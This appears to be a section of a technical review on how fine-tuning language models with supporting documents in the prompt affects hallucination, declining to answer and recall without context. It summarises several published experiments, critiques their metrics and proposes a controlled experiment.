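| **Unknown questions: declined** | 85.32% | 85.63% |

The gain on unknown questions is negligible, at 0.31 points. On known questions, the model answered correctly slightly more often and wrongly declined slightly less often, though it still declined a third of the questions it could have answered. Both models were trained on some "I don't know" answers, which presumably account for most of the declining.

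The habit carried over from invented facts to real ones. In a further version, Liu and colleagues varied how many rewordings of each fact the knowledge adapter was trained on. The target answer expressed certainty for facts with 15 rewordings, began "I think it might be" for those with six, and combined an admission of not knowing with a guess for those with one. On real questions, the model then tended to express more certainty about subjects with more Wikipedia views.

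*ConfQA* (2025), from Meta, directly trains a model to keep its answer when the answer is right and to say "I am unsure" when it is wrong. This cut hallucination rates from 20–40% to under 5% on several benchmarks, provided the prompt also told the model to answer only if confident. Without that instruction, the rate stayed at 15–25%. So even a model trained to admit ignorance may need an instruction to do so, which makes it less likely that a model trained only to answer with the facts supplied would develop this behavior on its own.

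### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Prereq-Tune still differs from training with documents, because its prompts look the same in training and in use, and in both cases the model has to recall the answer from its weights. Removing K just leaves less to recall. A model that trains with Varnholt's note in the prompt practices reading and copying. Without the note, it gets a kind of input that its fine-tuning never covered, and it may or may not fall back on recall.

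There is some evidence that such differences matter. Liu and colleagues trained half of their knowledge adapters on single statements and half on short passages. Biography accuracy fell from 45.3% to 38.8% when they used only statements, and to 39.8% when they used only passages. If the form of an adapter's training text changes accuracy by about six points, moving the facts from the weights to the prompt could easily change it more.

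*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) introduces SynTra, a method that trains models on a made-up task with the facts in the prompt. The model sees a list of random names and has to return, for example, the first five with a first name starting with E. If there are fewer than five, the right answer is a shorter list. Any name that isn't in the prompt is invented, so a simple program can check the output. Before training, two models with 13 billion weights, Orca and Vicuna, kept to the names on the list less than 17% of the time.

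Jones and colleagues trained on this task either by fine-tuning all the weights or by leaving the weights alone and optimizing a string of numerical vectors appended to the system message (the standing instructions at the start of the input). They also ran both methods with a penalty for changing the model's answers to 50,000 ordinary reading questions. They tested the models on search results, meeting transcripts and conversations between doctors and patients, and GPT-4 judged whether each output contained anything the context didn't support.

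| Outputs with unsupported content, average of three tasks | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| **All weights, names only** | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| **All weights, names and penalty** | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| **System message, names only** | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| **System message, names and penalty** | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Every test supplied the context, and Jones and colleagues assumed that it always held the necessary information. The experiment therefore can't show what either model does without context, or whether it would decline to answer.

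It does count against the simplest argument for honesty, that a model won't learn to invent if all its training answers have a source in the input. Every name in these target answers came from the prompt, and fine-tuning all the weights still made Orca invent more when it summarized other material. Vicuna's 58.2% is weaker evidence because after that training its clinical reports mentioned an average of 0.2 medical terms from the conversation, down from 17.6, so it was hardly writing reports at all. Jones and colleagues suspect that the models picked up accidental features of the task. For example, the correct lists contained no line breaks, so a model could learn to avoid line breaks instead of inventions.

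### The closest test with documents

In *PrismRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether a model declines to answer after training with facts in the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 10,342 questions with reference documents. Some examples paired the right passage with a copy in which names, places or dates had been changed. In the others, the model had to write a plan and its reasoning before the answer. They computed the loss only on the response, and for the reasoning examples they kept only responses that reached the correct answer.

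Each test answer was counted as accurate, hallucinated or missing, with missing including cases where the model declined to answer. On CRAG, a benchmark of questions with web pages attached, training raised accurate answers from 59.1% to 62.1% and lowered hallucinated ones from 24.9% to 22.9% and missing ones from 16.0% to 15.1%. The fine-tuned model also hallucinated less than the original on all four sets of questions tested without documents.

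That is encouraging, but the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so it can't show that the documents were responsible. Practice in planning and reasoning could have had the same effect, and Kachuee and colleagues ran the test to demonstrate the improved reasoning. This explanation is more plausible because the average score with documents (accurate minus hallucinated) fell from 78.4% to 73.1% when they trained on the final answers alone, with no plan or reasoning. Isolating the effect of the documents would require a second model trained on the same questions and reasoning style without the documents.

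### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have fine-tuned two otherwise identical models, one with the facts in the prompt and one without, and then compared how often each declines to answer when given no context. Most of the parts needed for such a study already exist. Becker and colleagues' definition of the problem covers this case, since it says a claim requires stored knowledge only if the prompt doesn't already provide it. By that definition, adding Varnholt's note to the prompt makes a harmful training example harmless, even though the answer stays the same. But they tested removing claims from the answer, not supplying them in the prompt.

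The experiment would start from a few thousand questions that the model can answer only with a document. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a suitable filter. A teacher model answers each question with and without the document, and a judge scores both answers against a list of criteria. The question stays in if the answer with the document passes at least 60% of the criteria, the answer from memory passes at most 30%, and the two scores are at least 40 points apart. In this experiment, the model to be trained should replace the teacher in the filter, since the teacher may have learned facts that it hasn't.

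The same base model would then train separately on each of these sets:

| Training input | Target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Question about Varnholt** | 1887 | Ordinary training on an unknown fact |
| **Question and Varnholt's note** | 1887 | The effect of supplying the fact |
| **Question and an unrelated note** | 1887 | Control for length and format |
| **Question, with the year in a removable adapter** | 1887 | Prereq-Tune, for comparison |
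| **Question about Darwin** | 1809 | Training with no unknown facts |

A model trained without any "I don't know" answers may not produce any, whatever else it has learned, so one round of the experiment should include some and another should have none. But if every answered question comes with a note and every declined one comes without, the model can learn to decline whenever there is no note. It would seem honest about Varnholt but would also refuse to say when Darwin was born. To prevent this, every training set should contain the same block of questions without notes, with answers for known facts and "I don't know" for unknown ones. The experiment would then measure whether the remaining examples strengthen or weaken the model's tendency to answer what it knows and decline what it doesn't.

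The test would supply no context and ask about facts the base model knew, obscure facts about real people, and invented people. Any birth year given for an invented person is a confabulation. So is any mention of a note, since the test supplies none, and these mentions should be counted separately. When a model declines a question the base model could answer, asking for its best guess would help show whether it withheld the fact or lost it in training.

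All the models would need the same test prompts, because wording alone can change how often a model declines to answer. When Kachuee and colleagues removed an emphasis on saying "I don't know" from a Llama model's instructions, missing answers fell from 21.4% to 12.1%. That drop is far larger than the 0.31 points that separated Prereq-Tune from the older method, so the experiment should use at least two prompts, one that invites the model to decline and one that doesn't mention declining.

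## The same instruction data with and without supporting documents

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same base model on the same instructions and answers, but gave only one copy the supporting documents during training. They then tested both copies with and without documents, and compared how many questions each got right but not how often each declined to answer.

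### One set of answers, two kinds of input

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) originally built the training data for *Self-RAG*, to teach a model when to search and how to judge what it finds. They went through existing answers sentence by sentence and inserted retrieved passages before each sentence where a second model judged that a document would help. Lee and colleagues kept only the roughly 29,000 examples with relevant passages.

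The first version of *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) includes a training example that asks for a fact about recycling. The target answer is that Europe recycled 3.67 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2018. One copy of the model trains on this example without a supporting passage. The other trains with a passage containing the figure placed just before the answer, and the loss covers only the answer.

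Lee and colleagues did this with three base models and tested each copy on eleven datasets with documents supplied. The last two columns below show results on one of these datasets, where the document contains a false answer and the model earns points by repeating it.

| Base model | All eleven: trained without documents | All eleven: trained with documents | False documents: trained without | False documents: trained with |
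|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The gain averages about 15 points on the false documents and 4.5 on the other ten datasets, so a good part of what the model learned is to defer to the document. Lee and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters for larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, and found a similar overall gain of about 5 points.

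Some of this gain may just come from familiarity, because the test documents came in the same form as the training documents, and the other copy had not been trained on that form. The advantage shrank as the number of retrieved documents rose toward 20. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model trained to rely on its documents is easier to mislead with irrelevant ones.

When tested without documents, the copy trained with documents did worse than the copy trained without them. Lee and colleagues show this only in bar charts, but their LoRA results allow a rough estimate of the gap. They tested a setup that sends questions with documents to the copy trained with documents, and all other questions to the copy trained without them. This setup averaged 54.5 over both kinds of question, against 52.9 for the copy trained with documents on its own. The two differ only on questions without documents,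 so if those make up half the average, the gap on them is about 3 points. This estimate is shaky, because the same arithmetic implies that training with documents gains 8.6 points on questions with documents, while the scores for the individual datasets give a gain of 2.7.

A loss of this kind is context dependence as defined earlier, and Uzunoglu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they varied the amount of relevant context. But Lee and colleagues compared the two fine-tuned copies only with each other, not with the base model, so training with documents may have weakened recall, or training without them may have improved it.

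### What changes inside the model

As a model writes each token, its attention weights control how much information it takes from each earlier token. Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the text got the highest weight for each token of an answer. In the copy trained with documents, the document got the highest weight for 60.6% of tokens and the model's own answer so far for 31.7%. In the copy trained without them, the figures were 23.6% and 51.1%. The loss has no term for attention, so the model must have learned to attend to the document because doing so made the answers easier to predict.

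They also compared each copy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, with and without the document. The closer the cosine similarity is to 1, the less the document changed the direction of these lists. The average was 0.83 for the copy trained without documents and 0.55 for the copy trained with them. In the second copy's early layers, the similarity fell to about 0.3.

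Lee and colleagues interpret the low similarity as a sign that the model actively uses the document. The accuracy results fit that interpretation, but the similarity measurement alone can't establish it. Similarity would also be low if removing the document put the model into an unusual state, which is quite possible for a model trained with a document in every example.

### Training on false facts

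In 2025, Lee and colleagues explained the loss without documents as forgetting. They suggested that a model that never needs its stored knowledge during training slowly loses it. An experiment they ran for the 2026 version points to a different explanation.

Lee and colleagues first made a false version of the training set. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer and then a Wikipedia-style passage of about 100 words supporting it. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4o then had to pick the answer that the passage supported. They kept the example only if GPT-4o picked the wrong answer, as it did for more than 95% of the examples.

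Lee and colleagues trained four models, one on each combination of true or false answers, with or without supporting passages. For a question about when Darwin was born, for example, the true answer would be 1809 and the false one 1812, and any passage included would give the same year as the answer.

For the test, they had GPT-5 turn 1,000 sampled examples into sentences ending in a blank, such as "Charles Darwin was born in the year ___". Each model completed these with and without a passage, and they scored its completions against both the true answers and the false ones.

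When tested without passages, the model trained on false answers alone had learned many of them and lost much of its knowledge of the true ones. The model trained on the same false answers with passages had learned fewer of them and kept more of the true ones. It could get the false answer, 1812, from the passage, so training did little to overwrite the true one, 1809. When the test included a passage, the models trained with passages scored higher, whether the passage was true or false.

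So storing less can protect what a model already knows. This weakens the forgetting explanation, at least as a general account, because the training that was supposed to cause forgetting preserved more of the old facts here. Supplying the source next to each answer also limits how many errors from a fine-tuning set end up in the weights, though the model will still repeat an error when a document contains it.

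The protection may not extend to other facts. Lee and colleagues asked about the facts that the false answers had contradicted, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured forgetting on facts they had kept out of training. If storing new facts is what disturbs neighboring ones, as Kaplan and colleagues argue, passages should protect those too, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

It also didn't test whether training on falsehoods makes a model less truthful in general. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026), a paper on making models forget things, found that models fine-tuned on false answers also hallucinated more on unrelated tasks. It would be useful to know whether including a passage that supports each false answer in the training data prevents this, since the model would then be reporting a source rather than making something up.

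### Transfer to images

Lee and colleagues next used the fine-tuned language models to build models that describe images. A separate network encodes the image, and a small connecting layer converts the encoding into input for the language model. The team trained the connecting layer first, then the layer and the language model together, using the same image data for both copies. Any difference between the copies should therefore come from the earlier training on text.

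Most results favor the copy trained with documents. On one set of image questions, it led by an average of 8.8 points under the usual grading instructions and by 18.1 points under instructions to penalize invented details heavily. In detailed captions, the share of correct facts rose from 52.6% to 57.2% with Llama 3.1, while coverage of the reference description stayed at 56.5%, so the gain didn't come from leaving things out.

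The results on AMBER, a benchmark that checks image descriptions for invented objects, are less consistent than the paper suggests. In each cell below, the first figure is for the copy trained without documents and the second for the copy trained with them.

| Language model | Invented objects, as a share of objects mentioned | Descriptions with any invented object ("Hal") | Share of real objects mentioned |
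|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 9.3% → 7.3% | 38.8% → 30.5% | 47.8% → 48.0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 9.1% → 8.6% | 39.8% → 47.2% | 53.8% → 54.6% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 8.5% → 7.2% | 34.4% → 40.2% | 49.1% → 52.9% |

Lee and colleagues mark higher values in the "Hal" column as better. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, define Hal as the proportion of responses with hallucinations and mark lower values as better. By that definition, two of the three models got worse. The overall benchmark score still rose for all three, but the formula for that score doesn't include Hal.

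The share of invented objects fell, but more descriptions contained one, which is odd. Longer descriptions could explain this, since each extra object is another chance to make a mistake. But with Llama 3.1 the share of real objects mentioned rose by less than a point, so the descriptions probably didn't get much longer. Either the model invented slightly fewer objects but spread them over more descriptions, or the column contains an error. The other measures still support some transfer from documents to images, but not the claim that it consistently reduced hallucination.

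### An earlier cost in following instructions

Lee and colleagues found that training with documents did not lower scores on seven standard tests of language understanding and common sense (68.4 against 68.2). An earlier study, *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found a large drop in a different skill after further training Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to answer questions and summarize from supplied text.

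Vicuna's faithfulness rose from 0.43 to 0.82 on tasks where it writes its own sentences, and from 0.10 to 0.92 on tasks where it should copy a phrase. GPT-4's rating of how well it followed open-ended instructions fell from 0.79 to 0.49. The second gain in faithfulness is somewhat exaggerated, because the prompt format was new to Vicuna. The copying score also measures only whether the answer appears in the supplied text, so a wrong phrase from the right passage gets full marks.

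Shorter responses explain some of the drop. The model may have learned to be brief from the training data, since the answers in one of the training sets average six tokens. In a separate check, the rating fell by 36.8% over all responses and by 22.0% over those that stayed about as long as before.

Wu and colleagues also found the trade-off in the opposite direction. When they took a model already trained on supplied text and fine-tuned it on general instructions without context, its faithfulness on the writing tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

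In both directions, the second round of training changed the tasks as well as the context, so these results don't show how much of the damage came from the documents. Lee and colleagues kept the instructions and answers fixed, which makes their study the better test of the documents' effect. They found no such damage, which suggests that the narrow tasks caused most of it in the older study, but this is only a guess because they didn't have anyone rate open-ended responses.

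### Mixing the data or routing between two models

If an assistant has documents only some of the time, its developer could train one model on both kinds of example. Wu and colleagues did this and recovered most of what was lost. Their mixed model scored 0.75 on following instructions and kept nearly all of its faithfulness (0.80 and 0.92). They improved it further by sampling several responses to each prompt, having automatic judges pick the best, and training on about 2,000 of those.

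Lee and colleagues varied the share of training examples that included documents while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Raising that share generally improved accuracy when documents were supplied and slightly reduced it when they weren't. An even split gave the best balance between the two.

Lee and colleagues then compared mixing with routing, which picks one of two models depending on whether the input contains a document. Averaged over nine datasets, with and without documents, routing scored 56.7 and mixing 55.6. With LoRA adapters, the scores were 54.5 and 53.0. They conclude that keeping two models is often better.

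The evidence for that is weak. The advantage is only 1.1 to 1.5 points, and part of it could come from extra training data. Each routed model trains on 29,000 examples of its own kind, while a model trained on an even mix of the same total size gets about 14,500 of each. In the 2025 version, accuracy with documents was still rising steadily at 29,000 examples. However, routing with LoRA requires little extra memory, since both adapters can share one base model.

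A bigger problem is that the router checks only whether a document is there. If a search for Edda Varnholt's birth year returns an article on her plant collection, the question goes to the model that relies more on documents and is worse at recalling facts. Lee and colleagues assume that the context is reliable and relevant, and suggest training a router to decide when context would help.

Another option is to tell a single model which kind of question it is answering. *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (2024) identified the training examples whose answers depend on the user's text and added an indicator to them. This reduced the usual loss of attention to supplied context in three models without harming general instruction following. Someone still has to decide when to use the indicator, which is similar to the router's problem.

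### Declining counts as an error

Lee and colleagues mostly use scoring that gives no credit for declining to answer, so the model could have lost points without documents by inventing more answers, declining more questions, or both. If all the lost points came from declining, many users would consider the model improved.

Sorting the responses into correct, wrong and declined would be easy but might not reveal much about honesty with this training set. Lee and colleagues describe the original answers as closely aligned with the models' existing knowledge. If models learn to guess from training on facts outside that knowledge, even the copy trained without documents may have had little opportunity to learn to do so.

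The 2025 version includes a training set of facts about invented entities, which is closer to the Varnholt case. Llama 2 averaged 49.1 on the eleven datasets after training on this set with documents, compared with 59.2 after training on the original set. But *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* includes no matching model trained on the invented facts without documents, and the models in this comparison were tested only with documents.

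Storing very few facts might help a model judge its own answers. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text so that they learn few facts. One of them got 3.9% of questions right on a no-context test, against 34.7% for its ordinary counterpart. When such a model had context, its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right than an ordinary model's, so declining the least certain questions would avoid more errors. These results come from questions with context, so they provide little evidence about what the model does without it.

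Nobody counted how often the models invented evidence, either. The most interesting one to check would be the version of Lee and colleagues' model trained with loss on the documents as well as the answers. It was trained to write a passage before each answer, so it might make one up when no document is supplied. The version trained with loss on the answers alone may be less likely to make up a source, even though it recalls fewer facts.

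## Changing how much relevant context the training examples carry

Lee and colleagues compared two training sets that differed in length as well as content. Uzunoglu and colleagues avoided this by putting eight documents in every example and changing only how many were relevant. They also tested the models with misleading documents and reported how the models performed before fine-tuning, so their results help show whether training with relevant context makes a model lose abilities it already had.

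### Eight sentences before each question

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. Uzunoglu and colleagues used four subjects (law, health, economics and psychology), training on 80% of the questions in each and testing on the rest. For every question, a Gemini model wrote eight sentences that support the right answer and eight that steer toward a wrong one. Each sentence counts as a document, so eight documents usually total only about 200 tokens.

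The correct answer to one question, about which condition is most likely to cause symptoms similar to anxiety, is hyperthyroidism. A supporting sentence defines hyperthyroidism as an overactive thyroid gland. An irrelevant sentence from another subject is about industries where companies copy a dominant firm's prices. A conflicting sentence, that people may mistake long-term malaise for anxiety, points toward Addison's disease.

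The team trained LoRA adapters for five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, with zero, four or eight relevant sentences per example. They also trained a version on the questions alone. These are the results for the largest model, with 14 billion weights, averaged over the four subjects:

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Supporting context in test | Conflicting context in test | No context in test |
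|---|---|---|---|
| **None (before fine-tuning)** | 85.4% | 36.9% | 63.5% |
| **Questions alone** | 86.6% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| **0 of 8 sentences relevant** | 86.3% | 43.0% | 64.7% |
| **4 of 8 relevant** | 89.8% | 30.2% | 62.3% |
| **8 of 8 relevant** | 89.8% | 28.5% | 58.4% |

Increasing the number of relevant sentences in the training examples from zero to eight raised scores by 3.5 points on tests with supporting context. It lowered them by 6.3 points without context and by 14.5 points with conflicting context. The extra text by itself seems to have made little difference, because the model trained with eight irrelevant sentences did about as well on all three tests as the one trained on questions alone.

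Training with four relevant sentences per example was enough to get the full gain when the test supplied supporting context, and it reduced performance without context much less than training with eight did. But it left the model almost as easy to mislead as training with eight.

The version trained on questions alone is the right comparison for measuring context dependence. When tested without context, the 14-billion-weight model trained with eight relevant sentences scored 5.7 points lower than that version. Across the five model sizes, the gap ranged from 1.7 to 9.1 points.

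Real documents might have a weaker effect. The supporting sentence about hyperthyroidism names the right option, and Gemini's instructions didn't rule this out. A model could have learned to pick whichever option the sentences mention, which is easier than any shortcut it could learn from most search results.

### Lost knowledge or a missed gain

The 6.3-point gap between zero and eight relevant sentences could mean that the relevant sentences made the model worse at recalling what it knew, or that only the model trained with irrelevant sentences improved. To help distinguish these explanations, the table gives accuracy without context, with the change from the original model before fine-tuning in brackets.

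| Model | Before fine-tuning | 0 of 8 relevant | 8 of 8 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 23.4% | 28.6% (+5.2) | 23.2% (−0.2) |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 39.7% | 40.6% (+0.9) | 37.0% (−2.7) |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 50.0% | 54.4% (+4.4) | 49.1% (−0.9) |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 57.9% | 57.6% (−0.3) | 55.9% (−2.0) |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 63.5% | 64.7% (+1.2) | 58.4% (−5.1) |

For the 0.6B and 4B models, nearly all of the gap is a gain that the model trained with relevant sentences missed, while for the 14B model most of it is a loss. Averaged over the five sizes, the gap is about half missed gain and half loss.

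The evidence for a loss is weaker than the evidence for a gap. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether accuracy without context falls as the number of relevant sentences rises. The fall was statistically significant for four model sizes but not for 8B (p = 0.06). They didn't test the comparison with the original models.

The results also differ by subject. In law, the 14B model still improved slightly after training with eight relevant sentences, from 38.3% to 38.8%, but it reached 46.4% with irrelevant ones. In the other three subjects, the model trained with relevant sentences ended six to seven points below where it started. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 140 to 180 questions per subject, so each of these drops is about ten questions.

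The test questions were not in the training data, so remembering the training answers would rarely help. The gain from training without useful context probably came from practice at answering exam questions from memory, which a model that always has relevant sentences doesn't get. Any loss is in how well the model uses what Qwen3 had learned in pretraining. The idea that a model doesn't store facts it can read predicts only that it learns fewer new facts, so it doesn't directly explain this loss.

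The old knowledge isn't gone, however, since detaching the LoRA adapter restores the 63.5%. This is a reason to consider sending questions without documents to a model without the adapter, as Lee and colleagues did with their own adapter.

None of this measures honesty, since declining earned no credit.

### Ruling out an unfamiliar input

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether a model trained with eight relevant sentences before every question does badly without them just because the input looks unfamiliar. They put eight irrelevant sentences before each test question, which should have helped if the format were the problem. Scores changed by no more than half a point at any model size. The 14B model, for example, scored 58.2%, against 58.4% with no context. The versions trained with irrelevant sentences stayed 3.7 to 7.5 points ahead.

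This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model needs some text in the usual place. But a question with only irrelevant sentences is also new to a model trained always with relevant ones, and the model may still base its answer on them. The model trained with four sentences of each kind had irrelevant sentences in its training examples, and it still averaged 3.1 points below the version trained with irrelevant sentences only. However, its training examples also always included relevant sentences, so it was never trained to answer without them.

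A useful further test would be to fine-tune the 14B model briefly on a few dozen questions without context. If it quickly returned to about 64%, it would have only picked up a habit of looking to the text, whereas staying near 58% would mean the damage went beyond that habit.

The results with conflicting context are clearer. With eight relevant sentences in training, models of every size scored below their original versions, by 6.4 to 13.8 points. The largest drop was at 8B, the size with the smallest gap without context. A model can therefore trust supplied text too much and do badly without it to different degrees, so a developer who tests for only one problem could miss the other.

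### What the information argument allows

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain the results with their theorem that a longer context can lower but never raise the minimum information the weights must hold. For example, suppose a cipher shifts every digit by the same secret amount, from 0 to 9, so a shift of 3 turns 4 into 7. A model given only the digits to encode must store the shift in its weights, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if all ten shifts are equally likely. If the prompt also includes a solved example, such as 4 → 7, the model can work out the shift from that, and the weights need no information about it.

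Formally, the information about a task τ in the weights W is

I(W; τ) = H(τ) − H(τ | W)

where H(τ) is the uncertainty about the task before one knows the weights and H(τ | W) is what remains afterwards. For the cipher, H(τ) is 3.3 bits. If the weights determine the shift, nothing remains, and the difference is the full 3.3 bits.

With the solved example in the prompt, the minimum a model must store falls to zero bits, but a model that stores all 3.3 bits still works. The theorem gives only that minimum, and training may settle on a solution that stores more, because it lowers the loss using whichever solution gradient descent finds first.

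### Tasks where no dependence appeared

The cipher is one of the tasks where dependence did not grow. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models, with 0.3 to 7.5 million weights, from scratch on four kinds of puzzle: operations on strings of bits, rearrangements of letters, digit-by-digit arithmetic modulo 10, and the cipher. Each prompt had solved examples followed by a new problem, and the loss covered only the answer to that problem.

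At test time, the examples followed either the right rule or a consistent wrong one. For negation, the right examples turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, while the wrong ones leave both unchanged. A model that has learned what the negation sign means can ignore the wrong examples, but one that takes the rule from the examples will follow them. The gap between scores with right and wrong examples therefore measures dependence on the examples. The models were not tested without examples because they had never been given such a prompt.

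On the bit and letter tasks, the gap grew steadily with the number of examples in training, and performance with wrong examples approached chance. The gap stayed the same for modular arithmetic and changed only at the longest context for the cipher. Larger models became more dependent on the supplied context in the bit and letter tasks.

Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models become dependent when the examples offer an easier solution than learning the rule. As a rough measure of difficulty, they averaged the size of the gradient (which guides how each training step changes the weights) over all of training. In the bits and letters tasks, this average fell significantly as examples were added, but not in the other two tasks.

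This fits their explanation, but the argument is close to circular. A model that solves a task by reading the examples makes fewer mistakes, and fewer mistakes usually mean smaller gradients, so the measure may reflect the dependence rather than its cause. Four tasks are also too few to predict which real documents would make a model dependent.

### Where training changes the model

Many researchers think that a transformer, the design behind these models, stores much of its knowledge in its feed-forward layers and uses its attention layers to draw on the context. Uzunoglu and colleagues divided the average gradient size in the feed-forward layers by that in the attention layers. A lower ratio means training puts relatively more pressure on the attention layers to change.

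They compared training on questions with eight relevant sentences each to training on questions alone, for five model sizes and four subjects. The ratio was lower with relevant sentences in all 20 comparisons, and significantly so in 19. The fine-tuned models also attended more to the supplied text at test time, as Lee and colleagues found for their own models.

A ratio of gradients can't show what the model learned in either type of layer, so the team then trained only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, always with eight relevant sentences. The table gives the attention-only model's accuracy minus the feed-forward-only model's.

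| Model | Supporting context | Conflicting context | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | +4.5 | −5.9 | −1.9 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | +9.0 | −10.0 | −1.9 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | +2.2 | −12.0 | −2.9 |

The attention-only models used good context better and were easier to mislead, and all six differences are significant. Without context they did slightly worse, but only the 4B result is significant. This is good evidence that changes to attention make a model follow its context, but much weaker evidence that they make it worse at answering from memory.

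This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, who protected old facts by training only the attention layers, because their training examples contained no documents for the model to learn to depend on. Freezing the feed-forward layers may prevent training from overwriting old facts while still letting the model learn to take answers from the context instead of recalling them.

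### Longer windows in pretraining

Uzunoglu and colleagues found a related pattern in pretraining when they varied the window, the number of tokens a model can see at once, from 512 to 32,768. They trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of long books from Project Gutenberg. Models of the same size had the same number of training tokens and steps.

On closed-book multiple-choice questions and language-understanding tests, accuracy rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then declined. For predicting ordinary text, the best window was about 8,192 tokens. The decline was significant at every size and on all three kinds of test.

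Something other than length must be responsible, because long windows neither helped nor hurt when the researchers filled them with unrelated 512-token pieces from different books. However, they ran this check only on the two smallest models and only for predicting text.

The decline may be due to less storage, but the models may also have had too little practice with short inputs. Every prediction in a 512-token window has fewer than 512 tokens before it, compared with under 2% of predictions in a 32,768-token window. The multiple-choice questions average 65 tokens, so a model trained on long windows has rarely had to predict from so little text. The unrelated pieces don't help distinguish these explanations, because the model has little useful text to draw on at the start of each piece.

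The best window depended on the length of the test items. It was 512 tokens for test sentences averaging 28 tokens and 8,192 for articles averaging 504. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the best window was about 15 to 32 times the average test length in all five cases. If long windows simply made models store less, there would be no obvious reason for the best window to follow the test length this closely.

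These models are also very small by current standards and were trained only on books, so the peak near 2,048 tokens isn't a recommendation for a large model trained on trillions of tokens. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared long- and short-window versions of two larger families, Microsoft's Phi-3 and the open OLMo 3, with 3.8 to 32 billion weights. The long versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons, but they had also gone through extra rounds of training, so the window may not be the reason.

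### Facts tied to the text before them

A model can become dependent on context even when the context doesn't contain the answer. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) updated versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by training them to predict texts that each contained several new facts. They then asked the models about each fact separately, without the text.

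The later a fact came in the text, the worse the models recalled it. A score for word overlap with the right answer fell by up to 56% between the first facts and the last. For example, if a biography of Edda Varnholt opens with her birth in 1887 and ends with the herbarium she founded in 1921, a model trained on it would probably recall her birth year more reliably than the year she founded the herbarium.

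However, the model had stored the later facts in its weights. When Zhou and colleagues put the preceding text back before the question, having checked that it didn't contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. The model had learned the herbarium's date as a continuation of the biography, and didn't produce it when asked about the herbarium without that text.

The paper proves that a single training step can have this effect in a much simplified transformer, where one relevant token and one context token get nearly all the attention. As a made-up example, suppose the model averages the scores from the two tokens. The relevant token gives an old answer a score of 4 and the context token gives it 0, so the average is 2. If training raises the new answer's score to 3, the new answer wins. But without the context token, the old answer scores 4 again and wins, even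 if the new one still scores 3. The proof covers only one step in this simple setting, so it shows that the effect can arise but not how large it will be in a real model.

Two attempted remedies didn't solve the problem. Splitting the text into separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but worsened recall of early ones, perhaps because words like "she" lost their meaning. Paraphrasing made recall worse throughout.

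Zhou and colleagues had more success with an added loss term,

L_align = average over tokens of KL(P(next token | all preceding text) ‖ P(next token | last k tokens))

where KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The term penalizes the model if its prediction changes when it can see only the last few words. Together with a second term that protects unrelated knowledge, this reduced the drop from early to late facts from 41.8% to 22.9%.

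A model can therefore score poorly without context even when a fact is in its weights, if the question doesn't elicit it. This is another reason some drops in the fine-tuning experiments may not be lost knowledge.

### Pretraining with something to look up

Some developers have built retrieval into pretraining, and got quite different results when they switched it off. In an early example from NVIDIA, *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) took a model with 43 billion weights that had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and continued its pretraining on another 100 billion with retrieved passages. They added an encoder, a small network that read the passages and passed them to the main model, which brought the total to 48 billion weights.

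After instruction tuning, Wang and colleagues removed the encoder, and the model did just as well. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it scored 38.9% without the encoder and 38.6% with it. A comparison model trained the same way but without retrieval scored 37.0%.

The model still received context in this test. Removing the encoder closed only one of two routes, since the researchers still put retrieved passages or the dataset's own text in the prompt. They had also switched the encoder off during instruction tuning, so the model had practiced without it. The result shows that a model can do without a particular retrieval component, but it gives little evidence of how the model would perform without documents, or that training with context leaves no dependence.

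Limited memory language models are at the other extreme, because their developers want them to depend on a database. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) had one model mark facts throughout Wikipedia and turn them into database entries. A second model learns to write a query for "Edda Varnholt, birth date" when the text reaches Varnholt's birth year. Software then inserts "1887" from the database, and the model copies it into the sentence. The loss excludes the inserted value, so training never rewards the model for producing the year from memory.

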